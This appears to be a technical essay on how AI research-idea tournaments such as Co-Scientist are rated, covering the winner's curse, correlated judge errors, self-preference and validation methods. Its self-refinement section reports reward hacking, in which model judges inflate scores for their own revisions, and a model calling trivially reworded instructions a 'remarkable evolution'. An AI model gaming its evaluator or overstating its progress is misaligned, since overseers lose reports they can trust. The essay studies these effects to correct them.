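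How much of this applies to Co-Scientist depends on when Google read the ratings, which is unclear from the description of the buckets. If each bucket shows the ratings at that point in the run, a growing pool and a growing number of matches would both push the curve up. If all the ratings date from the end of the run, and the buckets hold equal numbers of ideas, chance should push the curve down, because the earliest ideas have had the most time to play matches and their ratings the most time to spread out. The rise would then be fairly good evidence that the judge prefers the later ideas, or the position in which it sees them, though it wouldn't establish that those ideas are better.

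### The winner's curse

The top-rated idea in a pool is usually a good one that has also been lucky. The highest of many noisy ratings therefore overstates the quality of the idea, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

If ratings and quality both follow a normal curve and have a correlation of *r*, an idea rated *z* standard deviations above average has an expected quality *r* × *z* standard deviations above average. When *r* is 0.3, the top idea of 100 is rated 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality is only 0.75 above, and it has about a 22% chance of being worse than the average idea.

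Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 raises the winner's apparent lead from 2.5 to 3.2 and its expected real lead from 0.75 to 0.97. The larger search finds a better idea on average, but the apparent gain is more than three times the real one.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for a model judge. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared models' scores for hypotheses with working scientists' scores and found no correlation above 0.35. Those models scored each hypothesis directly, so a tournament might do somewhat better.

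Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a setting where they could check real accuracy. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, a program scored them on a fixed set of test items, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on another 600 items that the loop never used.

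The loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the real accuracy with 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were better than the one they would have replaced. The overstatement was most misleading when there was little left to gain. In the planned runs where a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an already good instruction, loops with 16 items recorded gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. Real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and didn't change on the second.

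Hu and Tang's model also gives a rule for estimating how much of a winner's lead is real. If the errors are independent, that share is the variance of the true differences divided by the total variance. If the ideas' true strengths have a standard deviation of 53 points, the same as the chance spread above, about half of the leader's apparent lead would be real.

Hu and Tang's result is optimistic for an idea tournament. A program scored their instructions against known answers, so a larger test set removed most of the error. In a tournament, more matches wouldn't remove the error that comes from the judge's preferences.

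### How verdicts shape the next ideas

Co-Scientist uses its judge's assessments to guide new hypotheses in two ways. The Evolution agent builds on the top-ranked hypotheses (the top five, in the pseudocode), and the system adds the Meta-review agent's summary of common criticisms to the other agents' prompts. New hypotheses compete with the old ones instead of replacing them, so a bad revision does little harm as long as the judge can recognise it.

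Gottweis and colleagues write that the Elo rating "is not the direct optimization target". Google Research says in its overview of the system that self-improvement "relies on the Elo auto-evaluation metric". Both statements can be true, because developing new ideas from the highest-rated ones can raise ratings without training the model to raise them.

Some of the feedback should make ideas better. In one of Google's examples, most reviews include the criticism that a proposed drug for the nerve disease ALS may not cross from the blood into the brain, and the summary adds this check to every later review. Another typical criticism, included in the pseudocode, is that a proposal "lacks a clear experimental plan". Adding a plan makes the proposal easier to test, but it doesn't make the proposed mechanism more likely to exist. A judge may reward adding a plan as much as changing the drug so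 that it can reach the brain.

Co-Scientist's published proposal to use the compound KIRA6 against leukaemia ends with a list of features that "address the feedback from the previous version". Some of these are real additions, such as tests on more cell types. The remark about feedback adds nothing to the idea but could still influence a judge.

Suppose that half of the lasting variation in a judge's preferences comes from the ideas' quality and half from their wording and format. Choosing the top ideas then favours both equally. If the next ideas inherit both, half of a 100-point rise in rating reflects better quality. The share due to wording and format will probably grow over time, because a model can always reword an idea but can't make a false mechanism true.

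Experimental results can interrupt this drift. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 023* that in August 2026 Google described an extended system that carries out whole research cycles and operates laboratory equipment. If measurements decide which ideas continue, an idea can't advance just because the judge favors it.

### Models that revise and judge their own work

Two 2024 studies tested directly whether a judge's scores diverge from real quality, by comparing a model's ratings of its own revisions with human ratings over several rounds. The models they used are now old, and the tasks did not involve research ideas.

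Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models translate sentences into English from Yoruba and three other languages. Each model then criticised and revised its translations for ten rounds, keeping a revision only if the model scored it higher than the current version. Scores ran from −25 to 0. A human rater also scored translations from Yoruba by three of the models, both before the first revision and after the last. The table shows how far each model's scores exceeded the human ones.

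| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement for any of the three. In one example, GPT-4 first wrote "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 called the rats "non-diabetic", but the contradiction remained. The human rater still scored the sentence −11, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

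A single graduate student rated only 50 examples from each stage, so these figures are rough. Revision did help on another task, writing a text that included about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in about 2% of first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round, though its own estimate of its progress rose much faster. Larger models and accurate outside feedback both reduced the bias.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied what makes a judge's scores drift further from human ones. One copy of a model revised college application essays five times, using scores and comments from a second copy. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores ended well above those of human readers, whose scores fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay on its own and took no part in the revisions, gave scores close to the human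 ones.

The gap was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but it was not statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores for its later essays did rise.

The finding about shared history matters for Co-Scientist because its summary of criticisms goes to every agent, including the judge. An operator can give such a summary to the writer and withhold it from the judge without using extra resources.

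A model's own account of its progress is even weaker evidence than its scores. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes runs in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions to improve them. In one run, GPT-4o called the 50th version a "remarkable evolution", but it had the same eight sections as the 49th, with words such as "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded".

Removing the judge from the loop would not solve the problem. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that kept revising its answers without a judge made them longer and eventually worse, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. When a judge had to approve each revision, later versions won more often. A biased judge can be a useful filter even if its scores overstate how much it has helped.

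### Evolved ideas on questions with known answers

Gottweis and colleagues tested the Evolution agent on GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They analysed the 134 of 150 questions on which an evolved answer had the highest rating. The best-rated original answer was correct on 70.9% of these and the best-rated evolved answer on 75.4%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 11).

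Those percentages correspond to 95 and 101 correct answers. The evolved answer had the higher rating on all 134 questions, yet evolution produced a net gain of only six correct answers. Both answers were probably right on many questions, so the higher rating was not always a mistake, but in most cases evolution had not turned a wrong answer into a right one. The analysis leaves out the 16 questions on which no evolved answer came first, so it doesn't measure the effect of evolution on the whole set.

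In a second test, the system had to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers. The average score of its best idea rose from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, and the interval for the gain ran from 0.05 to 1.7. This result is a little more encouraging than the first, although the scores came from an automatic evaluator. Gottweis and colleagues call the two results "strong quantitative evidence" that evolution drives quality. A modest benefit is plausible, but that description is too strong when one interval includes zero and the other nearly does.

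### How selection narrows the pool

Writing new ideas from a few winners reduces variety even when the judge picks the winners at random. Suppose the agent writes each new idea from one of five parents, and the judge then picks the next five parents at random. Two new ideas have different parents 80% of the time, so the chance that they descend from different original ideas falls from 80% after one round to 51% after three (0.8³) and 11% after ten. A judge with consistent preferences would usually narrow the pool faster.

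This calculation describes a loop with no new material. Co-Scientist keeps adding new ideas, combines several parent ideas, and prompts for "out-of-the-box" alternatives, so it should narrow more slowly.

How varied the first ideas are depends on the model. Bao and colleagues gave 26 models the research puzzles behind recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. The 19 models without built-in reasoning produced a narrow range of ideas. The seven reasoning models covered a wider range, and their hypotheses did not differ significantly in diversity from those of the human authors. An operator who uses a current reasoning model therefore has less reason to worry that the first batch will lack variety. The study didn't follow ideas through repeated selection, so it doesn't show how quickly a tournament narrows them.

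Both kinds of model still rarely predicted that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors made such a prediction, none of the models did. A tournament can't select these predictions if the writer never proposes them.

The judge may not detect a lack of variety. On a nine-point novelty scale, DeepSeek-R1 rated the models' hypotheses 7.30 on average and the authors' own 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in the experts' ratings.

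The similarity measure used to remove duplicates can also show whether the range of ideas is narrowing, if it is applied to random pairs of ideas from each round. If similarity and ratings rise together, the agent is probably refining a single theme. That is efficient if the theme is right, but leaves the laboratory with few alternatives if it is wrong.

### Testing whether later ideas are better

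The control that takes the least compute is to rerun the scheduler without model calls, keeping the number of ideas and their arrival times the same but deciding every match by a coin toss. Any rise in the best rating in this rerun comes from the rating arithmetic alone, so only a larger rise in the real tournament needs another explanation.

Anchor ideas give the ratings a fixed reference. Before the run, the operator sets aside ten ideas of mixed quality, preferably from people or another model family, and never shows them to the writer. Each idea under test is judged against every anchor in both orders, for 20 verdicts in total. Because all ideas face the same opponents the same number of times, their win rates can be compared between the first round and the last. The operator uses ten anchors because a ranking based on only one can change with the choice of anchor.

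The operator should also compare early and late ideas directly in a blind test. This means removing dates, version numbers and remarks about earlier feedback, putting all the ideas in one format, and randomising the order of each pair. About 200 separate pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate for the later ideas. The operator can use the old ratings to pick the top ideas from each period, but must compare them using new verdicts, since luck in the old verdicts helped to put them on top. The operator should also pick the same number of top ideas from each period, out of the same number of ideas.

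People can do some of this rating. In a blind check of 20 examples in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a model's reasoning was better after later rounds of training in 11 cases and after early rounds in two, a split that chance would rarely produce. A sample this small can reliably show only a large difference. Pan and colleagues never showed a reader two versions of the same essay, so nobody could guess which one was the revision.

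The judge that gives the model verdicts should come from another model family, keep the same version and prompt throughout, and have no influence on the writer. Hu and Tang tested a similar safeguard by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the loop's reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

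Suppose late ideas beat early ones 70% of the time with the tournament's own judge and 58% with an outside judge. These rates correspond to gaps of 147 and 56 rating points. The 91-point difference may reflect preferences specific to the tournament's judge, or the outside judge may be noisier. The operator can check for noise by repeating some of the outside judge's comparisons. The remaining 56 points could reflect a real improvement or preferences that both judges share.

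## Adding judges from other model families

Adding a judge from another model family can reduce self-preference in a self-judged tournament, and replacing the original judge can remove it, but neither corrects an error that every judge makes. Suppose a Gemini judge gives Gemini's ideas an extra 70 rating points, and all judges add 50 points for confident writing. Averaging in a judge from another family cuts the 70 points to 35, and replacing the Gemini judge removes them. The 50 points for confident writing remain however many judges there are, and the verdicts don't reveal this bias because the judges never disagree about it.

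### What an extra vote is worth

The usual argument for a panel is Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). If each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. When each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges, 84% with five, and 90% with nine.

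Independence means that one judge's mistake on a pair says nothing about whether another judge will make it too. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* judges has an error variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of one judge. Independent judges would bring it down to 1/*n*. The panel is therefore worth

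*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges, and however large it grows, it is never worth more than 1/*r*.

| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |

Adding a second, equally accurate judge also doesn't raise accuracy if a coin toss settles disagreements. If two independent judges are each right 70% of the time, both are right on 49% of pairs and they disagree on 42%. The coin toss settles half of those disagreements correctly, so the total stays at 70%. The second judge is still useful because disagreements show which pairs are doubtful. When the two judges agree, they are right 84% of the time.

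### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each of the 1,000 questions, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On another 1,000 questions from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers and the right choice is known, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

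On the inference questions, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had been independent, with the same individual accuracy, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On RewardBench, the majority vote scored 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 inference questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent errors would have produced a rate of about 0.02%.

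The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the usefulness of panels, because an operator needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on the inference questions, so the majority vote beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points. A panel is a reasonable way for an operator without labels to avoid relying on a weak judge, but an operator with labels gains too little from it to justify running the extra judges.

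Choosing judges from different developers gave little protection. The correlation between two judges from the same family was only 0.05 higher than between two from different families on the inference questions, and 0.11 higher on RewardBench. The highest correlation on the inference questions, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy, which required knowing the right answers, added only 0.2 points to the majority's score.

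Some of the correlation could come from the answer key. When people disagree on a question, an answer marked as an "error" may be a sensible minority reading that the models share. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. Neither task resembles a comparison of two proposals, so it is unknown whether judges' errors coincide as often on research ideas.

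### A preregistered test of swapping the judge

An operator without labels may check a result by repeating the judging with another company's model. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this check on 4,000 Chatbot Arena matches among nine models. Each match had one human vote. Five judges from three companies compared every pair of answers in both orders, and if a judge's verdict changed with the order, it counted as a tie. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, sample and analysis before collecting these verdicts, but they dropped a planned sixth judge for logistical reasons after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges.

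They had predicted that the rankings would stay similar when the judge changed, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the human one. The median was 0.67, and the values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The last column of the table covers the 23 pairs of models for which the human votes gave a statistically clear winner. It shows how often a judge's verdicts also gave a clear winner, and how often that winner matched the human one.

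| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Right conclusions, out of those reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Majority of the five | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did. They may be worse judges, or they may put more weight on things that casual voters overlook, such as factual accuracy.

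Han and Kim then looked at conclusions shared by two of the three low-cost judges (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite). On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the human ones, compared with 90% of the shared conclusions. The gain came entirely from removing Luna's errors. Half of Luna's conclusions were wrong, and requiring a second judge to agree filtered out most of the wrong ones. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't help, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one.

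Luna agreed with either of the other two judges on a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs, and seven of those conclusions were right. An operator who started with Haiku and used Luna as a check would have discarded 15 correct conclusions and kept the only wrong one. Without human votes, that operator couldn't have known which of the two judges was at fault. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so it might do better with another setting.

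Collecting more verdicts did not make Luna a reliable judge. On 16 of the 23 pairs, it failed to reliably reproduce the human result at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human result on 22 of the pairs with 25 verdicts each.

### Which companies' models each judge favoured

Han and Kim also measured how much more often each judge chose each company's models than human voters did. The figures are in percentage points, and the last column compares the judge's figure for its own company with its average for the others.

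| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own company minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 | +17.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 | +12.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 | −3.9 |
| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 | +19.3 |

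Flash-Lite's 19-point preference for Google is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Voters ranked Google's and OpenAI's models in the top four places, Alibaba's fifth, Mistral's sixth and Anthropic's three last. The figures for Flash-Lite and Haiku follow that order exactly. A judge that matched the voters' preferences but made fewer random mistakes than a single voter would produce the same pattern, because it would choose the popular models even more often than voters did. This doesn't explain the results for Opus and Sonnet, which favoured Anthropic's models even though voters ranked them last.

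Luna's row matters most for choosing a judge. OpenAI's model favoured Anthropic's answers by 24.5 points, more than any of Anthropic's own judges did, so a judge from outside the writer's family isn't necessarily neutral towards that family. All five judges also rated Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than voters did, so swapping one judge for another would not have revealed that difference from voters.

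### Why one vote per match makes shared errors hard to see

In the 2,351 matches where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all chose a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time. If the judges had disagreed with the vote independently of each other, all three would have done so in 3.5% of matches.

Han and Kim warn against reading this as strong evidence of shared errors, because each match had only one vote. If all three judges always chose the better answer but 15.8% of voters chose the worse one, all three would disagree with the vote on 15.8% of matches without making an error. The same problem affects Arena's finding that voters agreed with unanimous verdicts from twelve judges only 60.6% of the time. When Han and Kim averaged over many votes, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion on the 23 pairs of models, which suggests that voter noise explains a good part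 of the excess.

The study used answers to chat requests and judged them only by their popularity with voters. Its rankings also drew on about 120 matches for each pair of models, whereas two research ideas can be compared on only one text each. Its figures therefore can't be applied to a tournament of ideas, but there is still a danger of choosing a judge like Luna without knowing it.

### Judges from two companies on research ideas

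Model judges can agree with one another on research hypotheses much more than they agree with scientists. For *HypoKG* (2026), a method of generating biomedical hypotheses, two judges scored each of 13,200 hypotheses, and no model scored its own. The main judge was GPT-4o (or Qwen3-235B, for GPT-4o's hypotheses), and the second was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two judges' total scores correlated at 0.78. In the study by Bao and colleagues, no judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings.

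These numbers come from different hypotheses, so combining them gives only a rough estimate of what a panel could add. If each judge has a correlation of 0.35 with scientists and 0.78 with every other judge, averaging two judges raises the correlation with scientists to 0.37, and averaging an unlimited number raises it to 0.40. Bao and colleagues also found that both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inflated novelty scores to models' hypotheses, so judges from different companies can share this bias. The judge that came closest to the scientists, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, searched the web before scoring. Giving a judge different information may therefore help more than using a judge from another company.

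Gottweis and colleagues had two OpenAI models and two Gemini models compare Co-Scientist's outputs on the 15 expert-written goals with outputs from two plain Gemini models and OpenAI's o1. All four judges preferred Co-Scientist's outputs. A bias in the Gemini judges toward Gemini text can't fully explain this, because any bias in the OpenAI judges toward their own family should have helped o1.

The result is much weaker evidence about the tournament inside Co-Scientist. The judges compared finished outputs from different systems, so they did not test whether the tournament's first-ranked idea was better than its tenth. Co-Scientist's outputs had also been through many rounds of criticism and revision, and all four judges may favor the resulting thorough style. Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

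### How many expert labels a judge can save

A small set of expert labels can correct for a judge's bias. Suppose a judge approves 60% of 5,000 ideas. Experts check 100 of them and approve 50, while the judge approves 62 of the same 100. The judge's approval rate is 12 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 ideas is 48%.

This looks like a way to get 5,000 labels for the price of 100, but the correction itself rests on only 100 ideas. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that even the best unbiased correction makes each expert label worth at most

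1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is right no more often than the system it judges (and at least half the time). Judge labels can then at best double the value of the expert labels, which means saving half of them. To approach that limit, the system must rarely fail, and the judge must catch every failure while wrongly rejecting an equal number of good answers.

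High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If 90% of an agent's ideas are sound and a judge approves 90% of them at random, the judge agrees with the truth on 82% of ideas. Its overall approval rate also matches the true share of sound ideas, yet its marks contain no information about which ideas are sound.

For pairwise verdicts, ρ is twice the judge's accuracy minus one, if both ideas are equally likely to be better and the judge errs equally in both directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the accepted paper in 71.4% of the Stanford group's pairs. By the formula, 100 expert comparisons plus unlimited verdicts from a judge with that accuracy are as informative as about 122 expert comparisons alone. Matching 200 expert comparisons would take an accuracy of about 85%.

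Dorner and colleagues also show how a judge can reverse the ranking of systems that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One system gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and another gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. Marked against the judge's answers, the first scores 90 and the second 80, because each extra right answer counts as a mistake. If all the judges on a panel share a wrong belief, they will mark down an idea that corrects it.

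The twofold limit on label savings rises to fourfold if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, so judges can save far more labels on tasks where checking is much easier than doing. This may be true of mathematical proofs, but it usually isn't true of untested hypotheses about a disease. In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chat answers, the savings exceeded twofold only when strong models judged a much weaker one. The theorem applies to any source of marks, including the majority vote of a panel, so extra judges save labels only if they make the panel's marks more accurate.

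### Rating models that weight the judges

Several ranking methods from 2026 estimate how far to trust each judge from the verdicts alone. Xu and colleagues, whose simulations showed how a plain fit can grow "more confidently wrong", multiply the score gap by a sensitivity *γ* for each judge:

P(judge *k* prefers A to B) = σ(*γ*k(*s*A − *s*B))

The higher a judge's *γ*, the more sharply it separates ideas. A judge with a *γ* near zero chooses between ideas at close to chance and hardly affects the scores. In a pool of eight judges, the best had a *γ* of 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had 0.05. That low value fits the *OSCAR* result, in which the same model nearly always picked the first answer.

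*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model that takes each judge's probabilities instead of its plain verdicts. For eight small models judging news summaries, the estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.72 with the judges' actual agreement with people. But weighting the judges by these reliabilities raised the panel's rank correlation with human scores only from 0.494 to 0.505, and the best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504.

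These weights favor judges that agree with the panel's shared ranking, whether or not that ranking is right. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with one coding expert and two generalist judges. The expert prefers answer A, which is correct but terse, while the generalists prefer answer B, which is polished but has a fatal bug. Pooling their verdicts gives A only a 31% chance of winning.

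Their model adds a second set of scores for consistent disagreements between judges, so the results can show that the panel prefers B and the expert prefers A. The operator still needs other evidence to identify the expert. The model is only partly robust to a large biased source. When the researchers added a biased source with about as many verdicts as all the other judges combined, the new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.17, 0.23 and 0.62 on three public data sets and −0.33 on a fourth. The simpler models did worse on the first three and about as badly on the fourth.

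### Choosing a panel

The operator should first exclude the model family that wrote the ideas, as Robin does, and then check that the remaining candidate judges are willing to evaluate them. *HypoKG* rejected Claude Sonnet as a judge because its content filter refused 14% of the biochemical hypotheses, and a judge that skips the most sensitive ideas can distort the ranking.

The next step is to test the candidate judges on about 200 pairs with trustworthy labels, because Kohli's estimates of effective votes stabilized at about that number. Each label should come from several experts or a known result, since errors in one person's labels make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are. A test of this size would identify a judge that does no better than chance, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a judge that is right 72% of the time from one that is right 75%.

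The same pairs give the error correlation. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 60 of the 200 pairs, and 36 of those pairs are the same. Independent judges would share 18. The correlation is

(36/200 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.43

so three such judges are worth 1.6 votes. If one judge is clearly more accurate than the others, it may be better to use it alone. If no judge stands out, two or three are enough, since at this correlation a ninth judge adds only 0.03 of a vote.

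A panel is most useful for the finalists. Comparing every pair of 20 finalists in both presentation orders takes 1,140 verdicts from three judges, or 380 from one judge. In the first stage, the same money is better spent on matching ideas against more opponents.

The report should give each judge's ranking next to the combined one. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas from several systems. On clarity, the new system scored 77% against its rival AI Scientist-v2 when GPT judged, and 34% when Claude did. The average of 55.5% would make the two systems look evenly matched, even though the judges had opposite preferences. In a tournament, a person who knows the field should review any idea that one judge ranks first and another ranks near the bottom, to find out what the judges disagree about.

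## Checking the ranking against known answers and expert judgement

A panel of judges can agree and still rank the wrong idea first, so evidence that a ranking is valid has to come from outside the tournament. Before anyone carries out an idea, an operator can test the judge on problems with known answers or ask experts in the field. Known answers are more reliable than expert opinion, but the problems that have them are unlike those a research agent works on. Experts can assess the agent's own ideas, but they often disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can match them.

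### Exam questions with an answer key

Gottweis and colleagues checked Co-Scientist's Elo ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They gave the system each question as a research goal, and its tournament rated the candidate answers without access to the answer key. The researchers then sorted the answers from all the questions into buckets 50 rating points wide and computed the share of correct answers in each bucket.

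Accuracy could rise from bucket to bucket just because the buckets contain different mixes of questions. If easy questions tended to produce answers with higher ratings, the top buckets would look accurate even if the tournament had ordered the answers to each question at random. The researchers therefore had plain Gemini 2.0 answer every question 32 times and used the share of correct answers to measure how easy the question was. Averaging that share over the questions in a bucket gives the bucket's reference accuracy. Suppose Gemini is right 90% of the time on 70% of a bucket's questions and 40% of the time on the rest. The reference accuracy is then 75%, and Co-Scientist's answers in that bucket would have to beat it to count as evidence that the rating tracks correctness.

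Even if Co-Scientist beats plain Gemini, the ranking may have little to do with it. Co-Scientist also searches the literature and revises its answers, which might give it the same margin at every rating. The ranking adds something only if the margin grows as the rating rises. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Higher-ranked answers were correct more often, with both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is good evidence that the tournament can move correct answers up the list when a question has one.

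The top-rated answer was correct on 78.4% of the questions. A useful baseline would be a majority vote among the 32 plain answers, which needs no judge. If a model is right half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options, the most common of its 32 answers will almost always be right. An operator who repeats this test should check whether the tournament beats such a vote.

### Why success on exams may not carry over

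A strong judge can often spot a wrong answer to an exam question because the answer conflicts with something already known. But several hypotheses about an unsolved problem may fit everything known, and then only an experiment can distinguish between them.

Co-Scientist's reviews separated correct ideas from wrong ones better on GPQA questions than on research questions from recent biology papers. Gottweis and colleagues measured the chance that a random correct idea gets a higher review score than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The standard reviews reached 0.629 on 1,680 ideas for GPQA questions, but only 0.521 on 600 ideas for the biology questions. Adding the Meta-review agent's summary of common criticisms raised the biology figure to 0.597 and barely changed the GPQA figure. These results are for review scores, not tournament verdicts, and the biology test treats the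 published hypothesis as the right answer, so some "wrong" ideas may also be true. Still, a judge that relies on such reviews gets much less useful information from them when the question is open.

Known answers can also test how well a judge rates novelty. The researchers gave the Reflection agent ideas that had already been published. It rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without web search and 2.38 with it. An operator can run the same check by adding a few published ideas to the pool.

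The published ideas were also treated as correct, and search raised their average correctness score from 7.4 to 8.46. That rise is weak evidence of better judgement because a reviewer who praised everything would score even higher, so a test set needs bad ideas as well as good ones. On GPQA, where the reviewer had to tell right answers from wrong ones, search improved the separation only from 0.643 to 0.651.

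### Accepted and rejected papers

Past conference papers are closer to research ideas, and their review scores are public. When Si and colleagues asked models which of two ICLR 2024 papers had been accepted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%. Their full results for one to six Swiss rounds, given here as average review scores, show where the gap between the top ten and bottom ten papers came from.

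| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
| Bottom ten | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Gap | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

Going from one round to five improved the ranking almost entirely at the bottom. The bottom ten's average fell by about a point, while the top ten's rose by only 0.14. After one round, about 600 papers tie for first place, so the top ten are close to a random draw from the winners, and five rounds should have found much better papers. The ranker seems to have been good at finding weak papers and poor at finding the best ones, although ten papers are too few to be sure.

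The researchers used results on these papers to choose both the model and the number of rounds, so the best figures probably include some luck. A fair estimate would need papers that weren't used for either choice.

Huang and Zhou found a similar weakness in ranking the strongest papers with GPT-4o-mini, which read only titles and abstracts. Its Elo ratings put 64.5% of pairs in the same order as the reviewers' scores, and more than 75% of pairs whose scores differed by at least four points out of ten. The researchers also compared five ranking and scoring methods with later citations. Among accepted papers, the human scores had a correlation of 0.43 with citations, while four of the methods, including both kinds of tournament, had correlations between −0.08 and 0.10. When accepted and rejected papers were considered together, these four methods were linked with citations because they separated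 likely acceptances from likely rejections, which doesn't help an operator choose among good ideas. The fifth method, which scored five papers together in one prompt, had a correlation of 0.33 among accepted papers. That makes it worth trying, but a sample of 74 accepted papers is too small to justify relying on it.

Newer models do much better than older ones at judging past papers. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 269 pairs of papers on similar topics from ICLR 2024, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. A model first reduced each paper to its goal, main advance, methods and experimental design. GPT-5 picked the paper with the higher overall rating 82.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 80.6%, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's mistakes were mostly on close pairs, where the ratings differed by an average of 0.11 on a five-point scale.

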